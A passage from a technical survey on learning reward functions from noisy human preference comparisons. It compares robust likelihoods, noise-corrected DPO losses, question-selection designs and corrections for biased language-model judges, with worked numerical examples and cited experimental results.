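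Merker and colleagues tested a related rule that maximizes information about only the reward weights that earlier demonstrations had left unclear. It learned more slowly than ordinary information gain with a corrected prior. It still started from the misleading posterior, so it had to correct old errors as well as learn the missing weights.

### A budget of 50 questions

Suppose many annotators can each answer 50 questions. One reasonable division is:

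| Questions | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Obvious answers | Detect random clicking |
| 10 | Known gaps, half at 1 and half at 2.4 | Estimate β roughly |
| 3 | One triple, the same for everyone | Test the link function |
| 31 | Chosen by reward-only information gain | Learn the reward |

Someone who clicks at random has a 1.6% chance of getting all six obvious questions right, while someone with a 10% lapse rate has a 74% chance. These questions can therefore identify spammers, but to measure ordinary lapses the learner has to pool answers across annotators or sessions. Prins likewise recommends estimating a single lapse rate from all of an observer's responses.

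The ten questions for β use two gaps because the best gap depends on β, which is still unknown. If all ten had a gap of 2.4, an annotator with β = 1 would answer all of them correctly 42% of the time and could then be mistaken for one with β = 4. With five questions at each gap, the chance of a perfect score falls to 14%. The estimate is still rough, so the learner should keep a distribution over β and continue to update it.

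The triple is useful only in aggregate, since about 250 annotators would have to answer it to reveal the 10% lapse rate in the earlier example. Measuring the position offset takes no extra questions. Many of the 31 reward questions will be near ties, and if the system randomizes and records the order of the options, the answers to these will also show which side the annotator favours.

Using 31 questions for the reward instead of 50 raises the standard error of the learned weights by roughly 27%. The noise questions are not worth this loss of precision if the weights can take any size and the system needs only a ranking, because a single wrong β̂ is then harmless. They are more worthwhile if the system stops when it is certain enough, combines answers from several people, or weighs the reward against something in fixed units. Annotators who return for further tasks can skip most of the noise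 questions. A robot that asks only ten questions in total has too few to spare for them and would do better to average over β.

### Making people fit the model

Designers can also try to change how people answer so that the answers fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a grid game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 at its goal. Participants learned these rewards, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

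People can judge such clips in more than one way. Under the partial-return model, they compare the points earned during each clip. Under the regret model, they compare how far each clip departs from the best possible play. A clip that collects a coin while driving away from the goal may win under the first model and lose under the second. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other:

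- Showing participants each clip's partial return or regret made their answers fit the corresponding model significantly better (p < 0.01 for both). This is only a proof of concept, since the interface has to know the true reward.
- Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked for both models, with ten participants per group. When participants then moved to a different game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out.
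- Changing only the wording of the question had a small effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on their fit to regret.

A later test of wording used a game with random outcomes. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to steer people towards a third model, based on expected outcomes, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret.

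A closer fit usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. After training in partial return, participants' answers matched that model more closely, yet the learned reward more often produced poor behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with partial return. The experiments also tested only ways to change which quantity people compared, not ways to reduce lapses or offsets. Because they excluded "can't tell" answers, they provide no evidence about how to handle indifference.

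Merker and colleagues instead let the robot name the feature it is unsure about before each question and ask the person to focus on it. The learner then sets β to zero for every other feature in that question, which removes those features from the choice formula. In their study with 12 participants, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. But participants did not significantly prefer having them, and some wanted to balance several features themselves.

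In simulations with a single unclear feature, learning with explanations improved at first and then got worse. The answers kept adding information about that feature but none about how to weigh it against the other features. Since the weight vector had a limited length, the other weights shrank as that feature's weight grew.

The simulated people always followed the instruction, but real people may not. Suppose one movement stays a unit farther from the person than another but comes a unit closer to the laptop, and the true weights on these distances are 1 and 0.5. The difference in reward between the two movements is 1 for someone who considers only the person, but 0.5 for someone who considers both features. If the learner wrongly assumes that the annotator ignored the laptop, it will estimate the weight on distance from the person at half its true value.

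## Likelihoods that tolerate errors in the noise model

A designer who cannot measure an annotator's noise can still choose a likelihood that does less harm when the noise model is wrong. Most of these likelihoods limit how far a single answer can move the reward estimate.

### The weight of a contradicting answer

Suppose the current estimate predicts log odds of u against the answer that the annotator then gives. The weight of that answer is the slope of the log-likelihood, which sets how strongly the answer pulls the predicted reward gap towards itself. For the logistic model,

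weight = σ(u)

This approaches 1 as the contradiction grows, so the most surprising answers move the estimate most. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, changed this when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of short clips. They assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, because people's chance of making an error does not fall to zero when the gap becomes extreme. This is the lapse formula with λ fixed at 10%, and it gives

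weight = 0.9σ(u)σ(−u) / (0.05 + 0.9σ(−u))

| Log odds against the answer | Logistic weight | Weight with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At log odds of 5, the learner treats the answer as a probable lapse and gives it about a ninth of the weight it would have under a logistic likelihood, but at a tie the two weights are almost equal.

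Assuming that some answers are random also limits a Bayesian update. No answer can have a probability below 5% or above 95%, so one answer can change the odds between two candidate rewards by at most a factor of 19. If the candidates give an answer log odds of +5 and −5, that answer changes the odds between them by a factor of 148 under the logistic model, but by a factor of only 17 when the model allows for random answers.

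Allowing for random answers also gives some protection against a β̂ that is too high. In the earlier example with β = 1, β̂ = 4 and a gap of 1, each answer lowered the log odds of the true reward by 0.40 nats on average. Assuming in the likelihood that 10% of answers are random reduces this loss to 0.09 nats, though the learner still moves towards the wrong reward.

Near ties, the assumption has the same effect as lowering β̂ by a tenth. When β̂ is four times too high and the robot asks about delays at its estimated tie, it still has 28% of its starting error after 100 answers, compared with 32% under the plain logistic model.

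The protection is a drawback early in learning, when the estimate may be wrong and the answers that contradict it may be right. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Some of those models may confidently predict the wrong answer, and the 10% assumption slows their correction.

### Tests with known errors

Statisticians call this a contamination likelihood, and Copas studied one for binary data in 1988. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared it with ordinary logistic regression in simulations where they knew which labels were wrong.

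The first test reversed 5–10% of all labels, all on comparisons with true log odds of at least 3.5. The contamination likelihood should handle such gross errors on easy questions well. Its weights were on average 5.3 degrees away from the true weights, compared with 8.6 degrees for logistic regression and 4.5 degrees for a fit to the correct labels.

In another test, 10–40% of labels were reversed at random, regardless of the gap. Both methods then missed the true direction by 21 to 22 degrees. The contamination likelihood recovered the size of the weights better, cutting the relative error from 0.63 to 0.39. With the normally distributed features in this test, random reversals mostly shrink all the weights by the same factor, which does not affect the ranking.

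Luo and colleagues prove that it is hard to tell from one answer whether its label is reversed unless the gap |Δ| is large. If the label is equally likely beforehand to be reversed or correct, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(β|Δ|)). This error probability is 50% at a tie, 27% at β|Δ| = 1 and 0.7% at β|Δ| = 5.

The designer has to set the error rate. In these simulations, the settings for every method were tuned on a fifth of the comparisons, for which the correct labels were available. Real datasets rarely include such labels. Assuming errors also reduces accuracy when there are none. With no reversed labels, the relative error was 0.31 for the contamination likelihood and 0.16 for logistic regression.

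### Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

Developers of language models often use simpler changes to the training loss. Let ε be the share of answers that the annotator reverses, so that a lapse rate of 10% corresponds to ε = 0.05. Let z be the predicted log odds in favour of the recorded answer, and L(z) = −ln σ(z) the ordinary logistic loss. Then

label smoothing = (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z)

noise-corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

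Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the noise-corrected loss so that its average over random reversals equals the loss on the correct labels. They show that label smoothing subtracts ε from the logistic weight of every answer, while the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.05, the weights are:

| Prediction | Logistic | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
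| Contradicts the answer, log odds of 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Tie | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agrees with the answer, log odds of 5 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

Neither loss reduces the influence of gross errors. In the simulation with reversals on easy questions, the noise-corrected loss gave an estimate 8.4 degrees from the true direction, hardly better than logistic regression.

The correction does remove the shrinkage that random errors cause. In the earlier example with 10% lapses and a true gap of 4, the logistic learner inferred a gap of 2.65. The noise-corrected loss with ε = 0.05 gives 4.00, while label smoothing gives 2.10, which is worse than the uncorrected estimate. Smoothing helps prevent overconfidence from a few unanimous answers by limiting the gap inferred from them to ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.9 here.

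The correction works only on average. For a single recorded answer, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so a flexible network could increase that gap without limit. The same happens even with unlimited data if ε is set too high, as it did earlier with an overestimated lapse rate. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their guarantee by limiting the size of the parameters. Their guarantee also implies that random reversals multiply the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

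In the main test, a language model learned to write positive film reviews from comparisons with 40% of the labels reversed. The average reward was 0.99 with the correction, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. The test excluded the closest comparisons, pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, the correction improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

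They tried four values of ε on the real comparisons and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. But held-out accuracy can be a poor guide. When Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data with 10–30% reversed labels, label smoothing had the highest accuracy on correct test labels but produced the worst responses.

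Newer methods let the error rate vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a separate model of the chance that each label is reversed, but its guarantee of fast convergence assumes that the initial reward model or policy is accurate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows two error rates per pair, one for each direction. As the paper notes, computing ideal weights requires the true answer probabilities, which are usually unknown.

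Luo and colleagues instead assign lower reliability to each answer that the fitted model strongly contradicts, and can reverse an answer completely. With 30% of labels reversed, judges preferred the method's model to one trained by DPO on the original labels in 55% of comparisons, compared with 40% for the noise-corrected loss and 34.5% for ordinary DPO. But the method identified only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. It also won 53% of comparisons with no labels reversed, so its advantage may come partly from something other than detecting the added errors.

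### Tempered and Gibbs posteriors

Tempering raises each likelihood to a power α below 1, which multiplies every answer's weight by α. With α = ½, the weight falls to 0.50 for an answer that contradicts the model at log odds of 5 and to 0.25 for an answer at a tie, so the contradicting answer still counts twice as much. With a flat prior, tempering leaves the most probable reward unchanged and only increases the stated uncertainty, so it can reduce false certainty but cannot correct a wrong estimate.

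If the robot that learns an acceptable delay uses a β̂ that is one third too high, the true variance of its estimate is twice the stated variance, and α = ½ corrects the stated variance exactly. If β̂ is four times too high, the ratio of true to stated variance keeps growing, so no fixed α is right for long.

A designer can choose α by predicting each answer from the earlier ones and keeping the value that predicts best. Comparisons between nearly tied options help little, because every value of α predicts about 50% for them. The designer can also simulate sessions with several plausible annotators, but the chosen α then depends on which annotators the designer simulates.

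A Gibbs posterior replaces the log-likelihood with any loss the designer chooses:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−η × loss)

For example, the loss could be the number of answers that a candidate reward predicts wrongly. A mistake then adds the same amount to the loss at a gap of 0.1 as at a gap of 10, which limits the damage from lapses on easy questions. The designer has to set η, because such a loss has no natural scale. With this loss, choosing η is equivalent to choosing an error rate, and η = 2.9 gives the same posterior as assuming the annotator reverses 5% of answers at every gap.

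Divergence-based losses fall between counting mistakes and the logistic loss. The density power divergence gives less weight to answers that are improbable under the model, and a parameter b sets how much less. At b = 0, it is the logistic loss. At b = ½, an answer's weight is 0.35 at a tie and 0.09 when the model's log odds against it are 5. Hölder-DPO, which Luo and colleagues review, also uses a loss that gives less weight to answers that strongly contradict the model's predictions.

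Such a loss can discount an answer only if other answers imply that the gap is large. If every question has a gap of 4 and the annotator lapses 10% of the time, minimizing the density power divergence gives an estimate of 2.65, the same as the logistic loss. A larger b discards more outliers but also more information from correct answers, so the designer needs some trusted labels to choose b well.

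### Hypothesis-space batch cutting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, combine active questions with a tolerance for false answers. Their learner keeps a set of candidate rewards without assigning them probabilities, and repeats three steps:

1. It samples 16 reward networks from the current set.
2. It looks for pairs of movements on which at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest, and asks the annotator about ten such pairs.
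3. It gives each candidate one vote for every answer it predicts correctly, and removes candidates with too few votes.

A setting γ determines how many votes a candidate needs. If γ = 0, a candidate must predict all ten answers, so a single false answer permanently removes the true reward. If γ = 20%, eight correct predictions are enough, and the true reward survives as long as no batch contains more than two false answers. The size of the gap does not affect the vote, so a contradiction on an easy question counts no more than one on a hard question.

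In simulations, Xie and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers and compared the method with an ensemble trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Ensemble, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Ensemble, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
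| Standing up (humanoid) | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

These are large differences, but the comparison favoured batch cutting. Its γ was set to the actual rate of false answers, while the ensemble used a fixed β̂ of 3 or 10 and made no allowance for reversed answers. A contamination likelihood with the correct error rate would have been a closer comparison.

The designer has to choose γ without knowing the real error rate. In the walking task with 20% false answers, γ = 0 performed much worse, while γ = 30% did little harm. It therefore seems sensible to err on the high side, although Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions. Their theoretical limit on the number of questions applies only to annotators who make no errors.

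A limit based on the correct average error rate can still be too low for some batches. If each answer is false with probability 20%, independently of the others, more than two of ten are false in 32% of batches. Batches of near ties exceed the limit more often. An annotator with β = 1 picks the worse option 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, so a batch of ten such questions exceeds the limit of two 90% of the time. The method will ask more such questions as learning proceeds, but the simulations did not test this effect because their errors were equally common at every gap.

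### Methods that need no known link

Other methods use only the direction of the preferences, so they need neither a link function nor β̂. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, such as σ(−z). Random reversals with probability ε multiply the average loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the same reward minimizes the loss for every ε below ½, and the designer does not have to know ε.

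In return, the method loses information about the size of the reward gap. If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, the average loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, just as it would if they preferred A 99% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues guarantee only that the learned reward ranks options correctly. That is enough to improve on the starting policy, but not to decide whether a risky action is worth taking.

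*Sign-SZPO* does not use a reward function. It makes a small random change to the robot's control policy, collects movements from the old and new versions, and asks which are better. The learner then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the majority prefers the new version, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The method assumes only that the link is smooth, symmetric and increasing, so that equal rewards produce an even split.

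In two simulated running tasks, the experimenters replaced the logistic link with a linear one. The average return with Sign-SZPO fell from 1,589 to 1,542 in one task and from 3,055 to 3,006 in the other. The returns of ZPG, a similar method that assumes the logistic link, fell from 1,734 to 1,346 and from 3,079 to 2,831. The approach that learns a reward model first did badly even with the correct link, so its low returns do not measure the harm from assuming the wrong link.

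Without a reward function, the learner cannot reuse the answers to train a different robot or to predict preferences between new options. Majority voting also requires many votes, because one term in the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes per step, so halving that term takes 16 times as many. Because the method compares slightly different versions of the same policy, its queries tend to be near ties.

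### Why a consistent offset remains

Xing's result on format and length bonuses implies that an annotator with such a bonus gives every answer with the same probability as an unbiased annotator whose true reward includes it. No choice of loss can distinguish the two, so a method that correctly learns the unbiased annotator's reward will also include the bonus in the reward it learns from the biased annotator.

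For example, take two equally good texts and an offset of 0.3 towards the longer one, with β = 1. The longer text wins 57% of the time. With unlimited data, the methods infer these gaps:

| Method | Inferred gap in favour of the longer text |
|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood, tempered or not | 0.30 |
| Density power divergence | 0.30 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 10% random answers, or noise-corrected loss with ε = 0.05 | 0.33 |

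Allowing for random answers makes the error slightly larger, because the learner corrects for lapses by inferring a stronger preference than the answers show. Methods that count votes are no better, because the longer text wins a majority of 101 answers about 93% of the time. Discounting strong contradictions does not help either, because an offset of this size shifts many answers a little and rarely produces one that looks like a gross error.

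Larger biases can skew the fit from the start. In one test, Luo and colleagues concentrated the reversed labels on comparisons with high values of an irrelevant feature. With 40% of labels reversed, every method missed the true direction by 58 to 60 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. They also describe a case where the reversed labels all point towards a different reward. The initial fit moves towards that reward, and because their method evaluates each answer against the current fit, its estimate stays near that reward.

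Nishimori and colleagues present their losses as a remedy for one-sided bias, and give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Their noise model doesn't cover this example, because it requires error rates below one half in both directions and this annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better. The recorded choices also contain no information about when that happens.

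*When Human Preferences Flip* comes closest to handling an offset, because its model can make the chance of a reversed label depend on features of the pair. As with FactorBT, though, the designer has to know in advance that length causes errors.

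## Choosing questions when the noise model may be wrong

A robust likelihood limits how much an answer can distort the learned reward. A designer can also choose questions for which errors in the noise model matter less. Most methods for choosing such questions come from experimental design, and few have been tested on real preference data.

### Bias and variance

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, asked where to take measurements when the fitted model is only roughly right. They distinguished variance error, which comes from noise in the measurements, from bias error, which comes from the model's inability to match the true relationship.

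In Box and Draper's simplest case, an experimenter fits a straight line between −1 and +1, but the true curve is quadratic. If the line were correct, the measurements should be as far apart as possible. If noise were negligible, their root-mean-square distance from the centre should be 0.58. When variance error (from noise) and bias error (from fitting the wrong curve) are equal, the best distance is 0.62. Even when variance error is four times as large as bias error, the best distance is only 0.72. Box and Draper concluded that a designer who has to ignore one source of error might do better to ignore the noise.

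They also proved a more general result for polynomials, that bias error is smallest when the measurement points have the same mean, spread and higher moments as a uniform distribution over the region of interest. For a reward learner, this suggests asking about pairs that resemble those on which the reward will be used.

The same trade-off appears in comparison queries. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1, the reward scale is already fixed, and the annotator has β = 1 but answers at random 10% of the time. The learner correctly assumes β̂ = 1 but wrongly assumes that the annotator never answers at random. The table shows the approximate root-mean-square error of the learned weight when every question has the same reward gap.

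| Reward gap | 50 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 24% |
| 4 | 37% | 34% |

If the noise model were right, a gap of 2.4 would be best for any number of answers. With the lapses, the best gap is about 2 for 50 answers and about 1 for 1,000, because more answers reduce the variance but not the bias.

### Random questions and importance weights

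The simplest safeguard is to choose some questions at random. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) suggest adding randomness, or spreading questions evenly over the available range, to hedge against a wrong model. Random questions also let the designer check the model's predictions on pairs the model did not select.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, go further and reweight the answers so that the fit represents the whole pool. When the pool is large, an answer's weight is roughly

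weight = 1 / (N × probability of choosing that question)

where N is the number of questions in the pool. Every remaining question must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a question that the learner would never ask.

Suppose half the pairs in a pool have a reward gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 4, but the learner asks about the small gaps 90% of the time. To correct for this, answers about small gaps get a weight of 0.56 and answers about large gaps get a weight of 5. If the annotator has an offset of 0.3 towards the better option, the correction lowers the learned weight of a feature from 1.90 to 1.15, where the true weight is 1. If the annotator instead has 10% lapses, the correction moves the learned weight from 0.68 to 0.66, slightly further from the truth. The correction recovers the best-fitting value for the pool, which can still be wrong.

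Unequal weights can also reduce precision. If the training loss varies equally for both kinds of question, 100 weighted answers provide as much precision as 36 unweighted ones. If the learner asks about the small gaps only 70% of the time, they provide as much as 84 unweighted ones. But Farquhar and colleagues show that weighting can reduce variance if the selection rule favours questions with large losses.

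Usually asking about the top-scoring pair and occasionally about a random one works poorly with these weights. Suppose the learner asks 50 questions from a pool of 1,000, choosing the top-scoring pair 80% of the time and a random pair otherwise. The full formula gives the random pairs a weight of about 5 and the top-scoring pairs a weight of 0.05 or less, so the answers to about ten random questions determine nearly the whole fit. Selection probabilities that rise gradually with the score avoid such extreme weights.

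Weighting the training data to correct the bias from active selection helped in linear regression, where each answer affects the whole fitted line. In neural networks it could be useless or harmful, because that bias sometimes reduces overfitting. Language reward models are large neural networks, so the case for weighting their training data is weak.

### Worst-case information gain

Choosing questions at random makes no use of what the designer knows about the likely size of the error. Another approach scores each question by the information it would provide under the least favourable noise model within a chosen distance of the assumed one. Distance is usually measured by KL divergence, and the chosen limit is called the radius.

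*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) applies this to the prior. In its example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition and can order one of two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of patients without it, while test B is wrong 18.4% of the time whether or not the patient has the condition. Both tests have an information gain of 0.22 nats at 50%, but test A's gain changes more if the true chance is slightly different, so a cautious doctor would choose test B.

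For comparison queries, their score works as follows:

1. For each candidate reward, measure how far its answer probabilities are from the average over all candidates. The average of these distances is the ordinary information gain.
2. Shift probability towards the candidates with the smallest distances, as far as the radius ε allows.
3. Average the distances again, using the shifted probabilities.

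The result is within ε of the true worst case. But the formula for the annotator's answers stays fixed, so the score does not protect against a wrong β̂ or unmodelled lapses. Go and Isaac mention a version that also varies this formula but do not explore it.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, vary both. They describe the choice as a game in which the experimenter picks a question and an opponent then picks the joint distribution of rewards and answers:

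max over questions, min over distributions within radius ρ, of the information gain

The solution implies that the learner should temper the likelihood of each answer by raising it to a power α below 1. A larger radius means a smaller α. With a radius of zero, α is 1 and the score is the ordinary information gain.

This example compares two queries when two candidate rewards are equally probable and β̂ = 1. In the near tie, the gap is +0.6 under one reward and −0.6 under the other. In the easier query, the gap is +2 under one and +6 under the other, so the annotator should prefer the same option under both rewards, and the answer is mainly evidence of how strong that preference is. The table gives the worst-case gain in nats, with the radius applied to each query separately.

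| Radius ρ | Near tie | Easier query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The near tie ranks first under the ordinary score but drops to second once the radius exceeds about 0.005. At a radius of 0.01, the opponent can lower the annotator's chance of picking the better option in the near tie from 65% to 58%. Halving β would have about the same effect. The matching α is 0.52, so the learner gives each answer about half as much weight.

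However, the same radius represents different mistakes at different gaps. Halving β produces a divergence of 0.011 on the near tie and 0.089 on the easier query, while a 10% lapse rate produces 0.0005 and 0.059. The radius of 0.01 that favours the easier query therefore excludes a 10% lapse rate on that query. Such lapses would cut its gain from 0.038 to 0.015 but leave the near tie's at 0.035, so a designer who worries about lapses should not follow this ranking.

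Neither paper gives a rule for choosing the radius. Go and Isaac doubt that anyone could usually set it in advance. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat α as a judgement about how far to trust the model, and warn that worst-case designs may be too conservative.

In their simulated A/B test, which compares the success rates of two versions of something, the results varied more than the model assumed. With 100 participants, the error was 0.106 at α = 1, which gives no protection. Lowering α to 0.147 reduced the error to 0.071, but lowering it further to 0.011 raised the error to 0.120. At α = 0.147 and below, the method assigned every participant to the same version.

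For the same A/B test, they also tried the score from Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, which addresses outliers and wrong noise distributions. This score kept participants in both groups but gave equal or higher error at every α. In a regression with heavier-tailed noise than assumed, the maximin method reduced the error of the best design by only 4%.

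### Errors that add up or cancel

Worst-case scores also leave out where the learned reward will be used. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start from the error on future cases. Let f* be the true value, f̄ the prediction of the best-fitting model for those cases, and f̂ the prediction the learner has reached so far. Averaged over the future cases,

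error = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the misspecification error, which no choice of questions can change. The second is the estimation error. The third is negative when the two errors point in opposite directions and positive when they point the same way.

For example, suppose the true reward gap of a pair is 1 and the best-fitting model gives 0.7. If the learner's estimate is 0.5, the terms are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.12, and the squared error is 0.25. If the estimate is 0.9, the first two terms are the same but the third is −0.12, so the error is 0.01. This is smaller than the error of 0.09 at the best fit, so a learner with a wrong model can be more accurate before it reaches the best fit than when it gets there.

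Tang and colleagues prove a bound that also multiplies the error by the largest ratio of a question type's frequency in use to its frequency in training. In the pool where pairs with a gap of 4 make up half the cases but only 10% of the questions, that ratio is 5, which is also the importance weight of those pairs.

Their selection rule, R-IDeA, multiplies three factors:

1. The ordinary information gain.
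2. A factor that rises if the new question makes the questions asked so far look more like the future cases. A setting λ controls its strength.
3. A factor that rises if a second model disagrees with the current one about the new question by more than a threshold τ. The learner trains this second model to fit the answers while staying at least τ away from the current model's predictions.

The second model is a proxy for the unknown best-fitting model, used to find questions where the estimation and misspecification errors have the same sign, so that new answers reduce their sum. But the theorem behind this step relies on inferring an error's sign from its size, which is not possible. If the best-fitting model is 0.3 too high and the current estimate is 2 below that model, the disagreement is large but the errors have opposite signs. In practice, the third factor seems to select questions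 on which two plausible models disagree.

R-IDeA was tested on fitting a straight line to a curve, locating two sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the main comparison for each task, it had a lower prediction error than random selection, ordinary information gain and a version without the third factor. In the line-fitting task, ordinary information gain did worse on average than random selection when the curve was quadratic or cubic. R-IDeA did better than random selection in both cases, though by less for the cubic. When the fitted model was correct, all the methods ended with similar errors on this task.

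R-IDeA's performance depended on the setting of λ. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random selection on the cubic curve and in the drug task. With λ = 1, it did worse than random selection when locating sound sources, but best in the drug task. A designer without the true answers would have no obvious way to choose λ. None of the tasks involved preferences, and adapting the method to comparisons would require a measure of how similar two sets of pairs are.

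### Averaging over noise models

A designer who can name the likely mistakes can include them in the model. An early version of this approach appears in Draper and Guttman's 1990s paper *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, which treats the terms missing from a fitted model as random when choosing a design. For comparison queries, the score is the reward-only information gain described earlier, averaged over whole noise models instead of only over values of β.

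The table applies this to the two queries from the worst-case example. In the first three rows the learner knows the noise, and in the last two it gives each of two noise models a probability of 50%.

| Noise model | Near tie (nats) | Easier query (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| β = 1 with 10% lapses | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| β = 1 or β = 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
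| β = 1, with or without 10% lapses | 0.039 | 0.022 |

The easier query becomes more informative when β falls to 0.5, because a noisier annotator makes enough mistakes to show whether the gap is 2 or 6. The easier query is therefore the better choice if the designer is unsure about β, but the near tie is better if the uncertainty is about lapses.

After each answer, the learner should also update the probabilities of the noise models, because an annotator's lapse rate or β usually stays the same from one question to the next. Huan and colleagues distinguish this case from noise that takes a new value each time, which earlier answers cannot help predict. They call extending the model at best a partial solution, since the designer must be able to write a better one.

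Looking only one question ahead also hides the harm from offsets. If the annotator has an offset of 0.3 that is equally likely to favour either option, the gain from the near tie falls only from 0.043 to 0.041, because a single answer is so noisy that the offset hardly matters. The same offset matters a great deal across a thousand answers, so the designer needs to score the whole set of questions together.

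### Biased judges on real preference data

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a score in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They combine a few human votes with many answers from a language model judge, whose preferences may differ systematically from people's.

Checking the judge against people beforehand is not enough, because the learner's choice of questions changes how often each of the judge's errors occurs. Suppose the judge gives option A a 60% chance in every pair of a reference set. People choose A 50% of the time in half the pairs and 70% in the other half, so the judge is right on average. If the learner then takes 80% of its questions from the first half, people would choose A only 54% of the time across all its questions, and the same judge would overestimate A by an average of six percentage points.

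In their model, the judge's log odds equal the human reward gap plus an offset that depends on features of the pair. Human votes have no offset. The design, called NAOD, selects questions in four steps:

1. Use past comparisons that both people and the judge have answered to learn which features predict the judge's deviations.
2. For a possible set of questions, calculate the information about the reward that remains after estimating the offset.
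3. Give more weight to reward errors that would change the final policy.
4. Choose the set with the lowest expected policy loss.

The second step is easiest to see with one reward feature, an offset towards longer texts, and near ties in which the options differ by one unit of the feature. If the text with more of the feature is longer in half the pairs, each answer provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the feature's weight, whether or not the learner has to estimate the offset. If it is longer in 90% of pairs and the learner has to estimate the offset, the information falls to 0.09, because the answers could reflect either the feature or the length. The learner then needs 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision. An ordinary D-optimal score for the reward alone would rate both sets of pairs equally.

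Du and colleagues tested the design on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 17 language model judges. They used 32 to 512 human votes and 256 to 1,024 judge answers, and repeated each combination on 15 random splits of the data. Every selection rule used the same method to fit the reward. The table shows the average policy loss, multiplied by 1,000, and accuracy on held-out human votes.

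| Selection rule | Policy loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, no new answers | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design without the offset adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced the policy loss by 29.1% compared with the same design without the adjustment, and did better on 14 of the 15 splits. Uncertainty sampling, which chooses predicted near ties, left the learner with a worse estimate than it started with. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an offset does the most damage when gaps are small.

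Accuracy improved by only 0.05 percentage points over random selection. The policy loss is also only a proxy for people's actual satisfaction, because it compares each policy with one based on a reward fitted to other human votes. The same method could apply to human annotators with an offset, but the designer would need some answers from people without it.

### When robustness costs more than it saves

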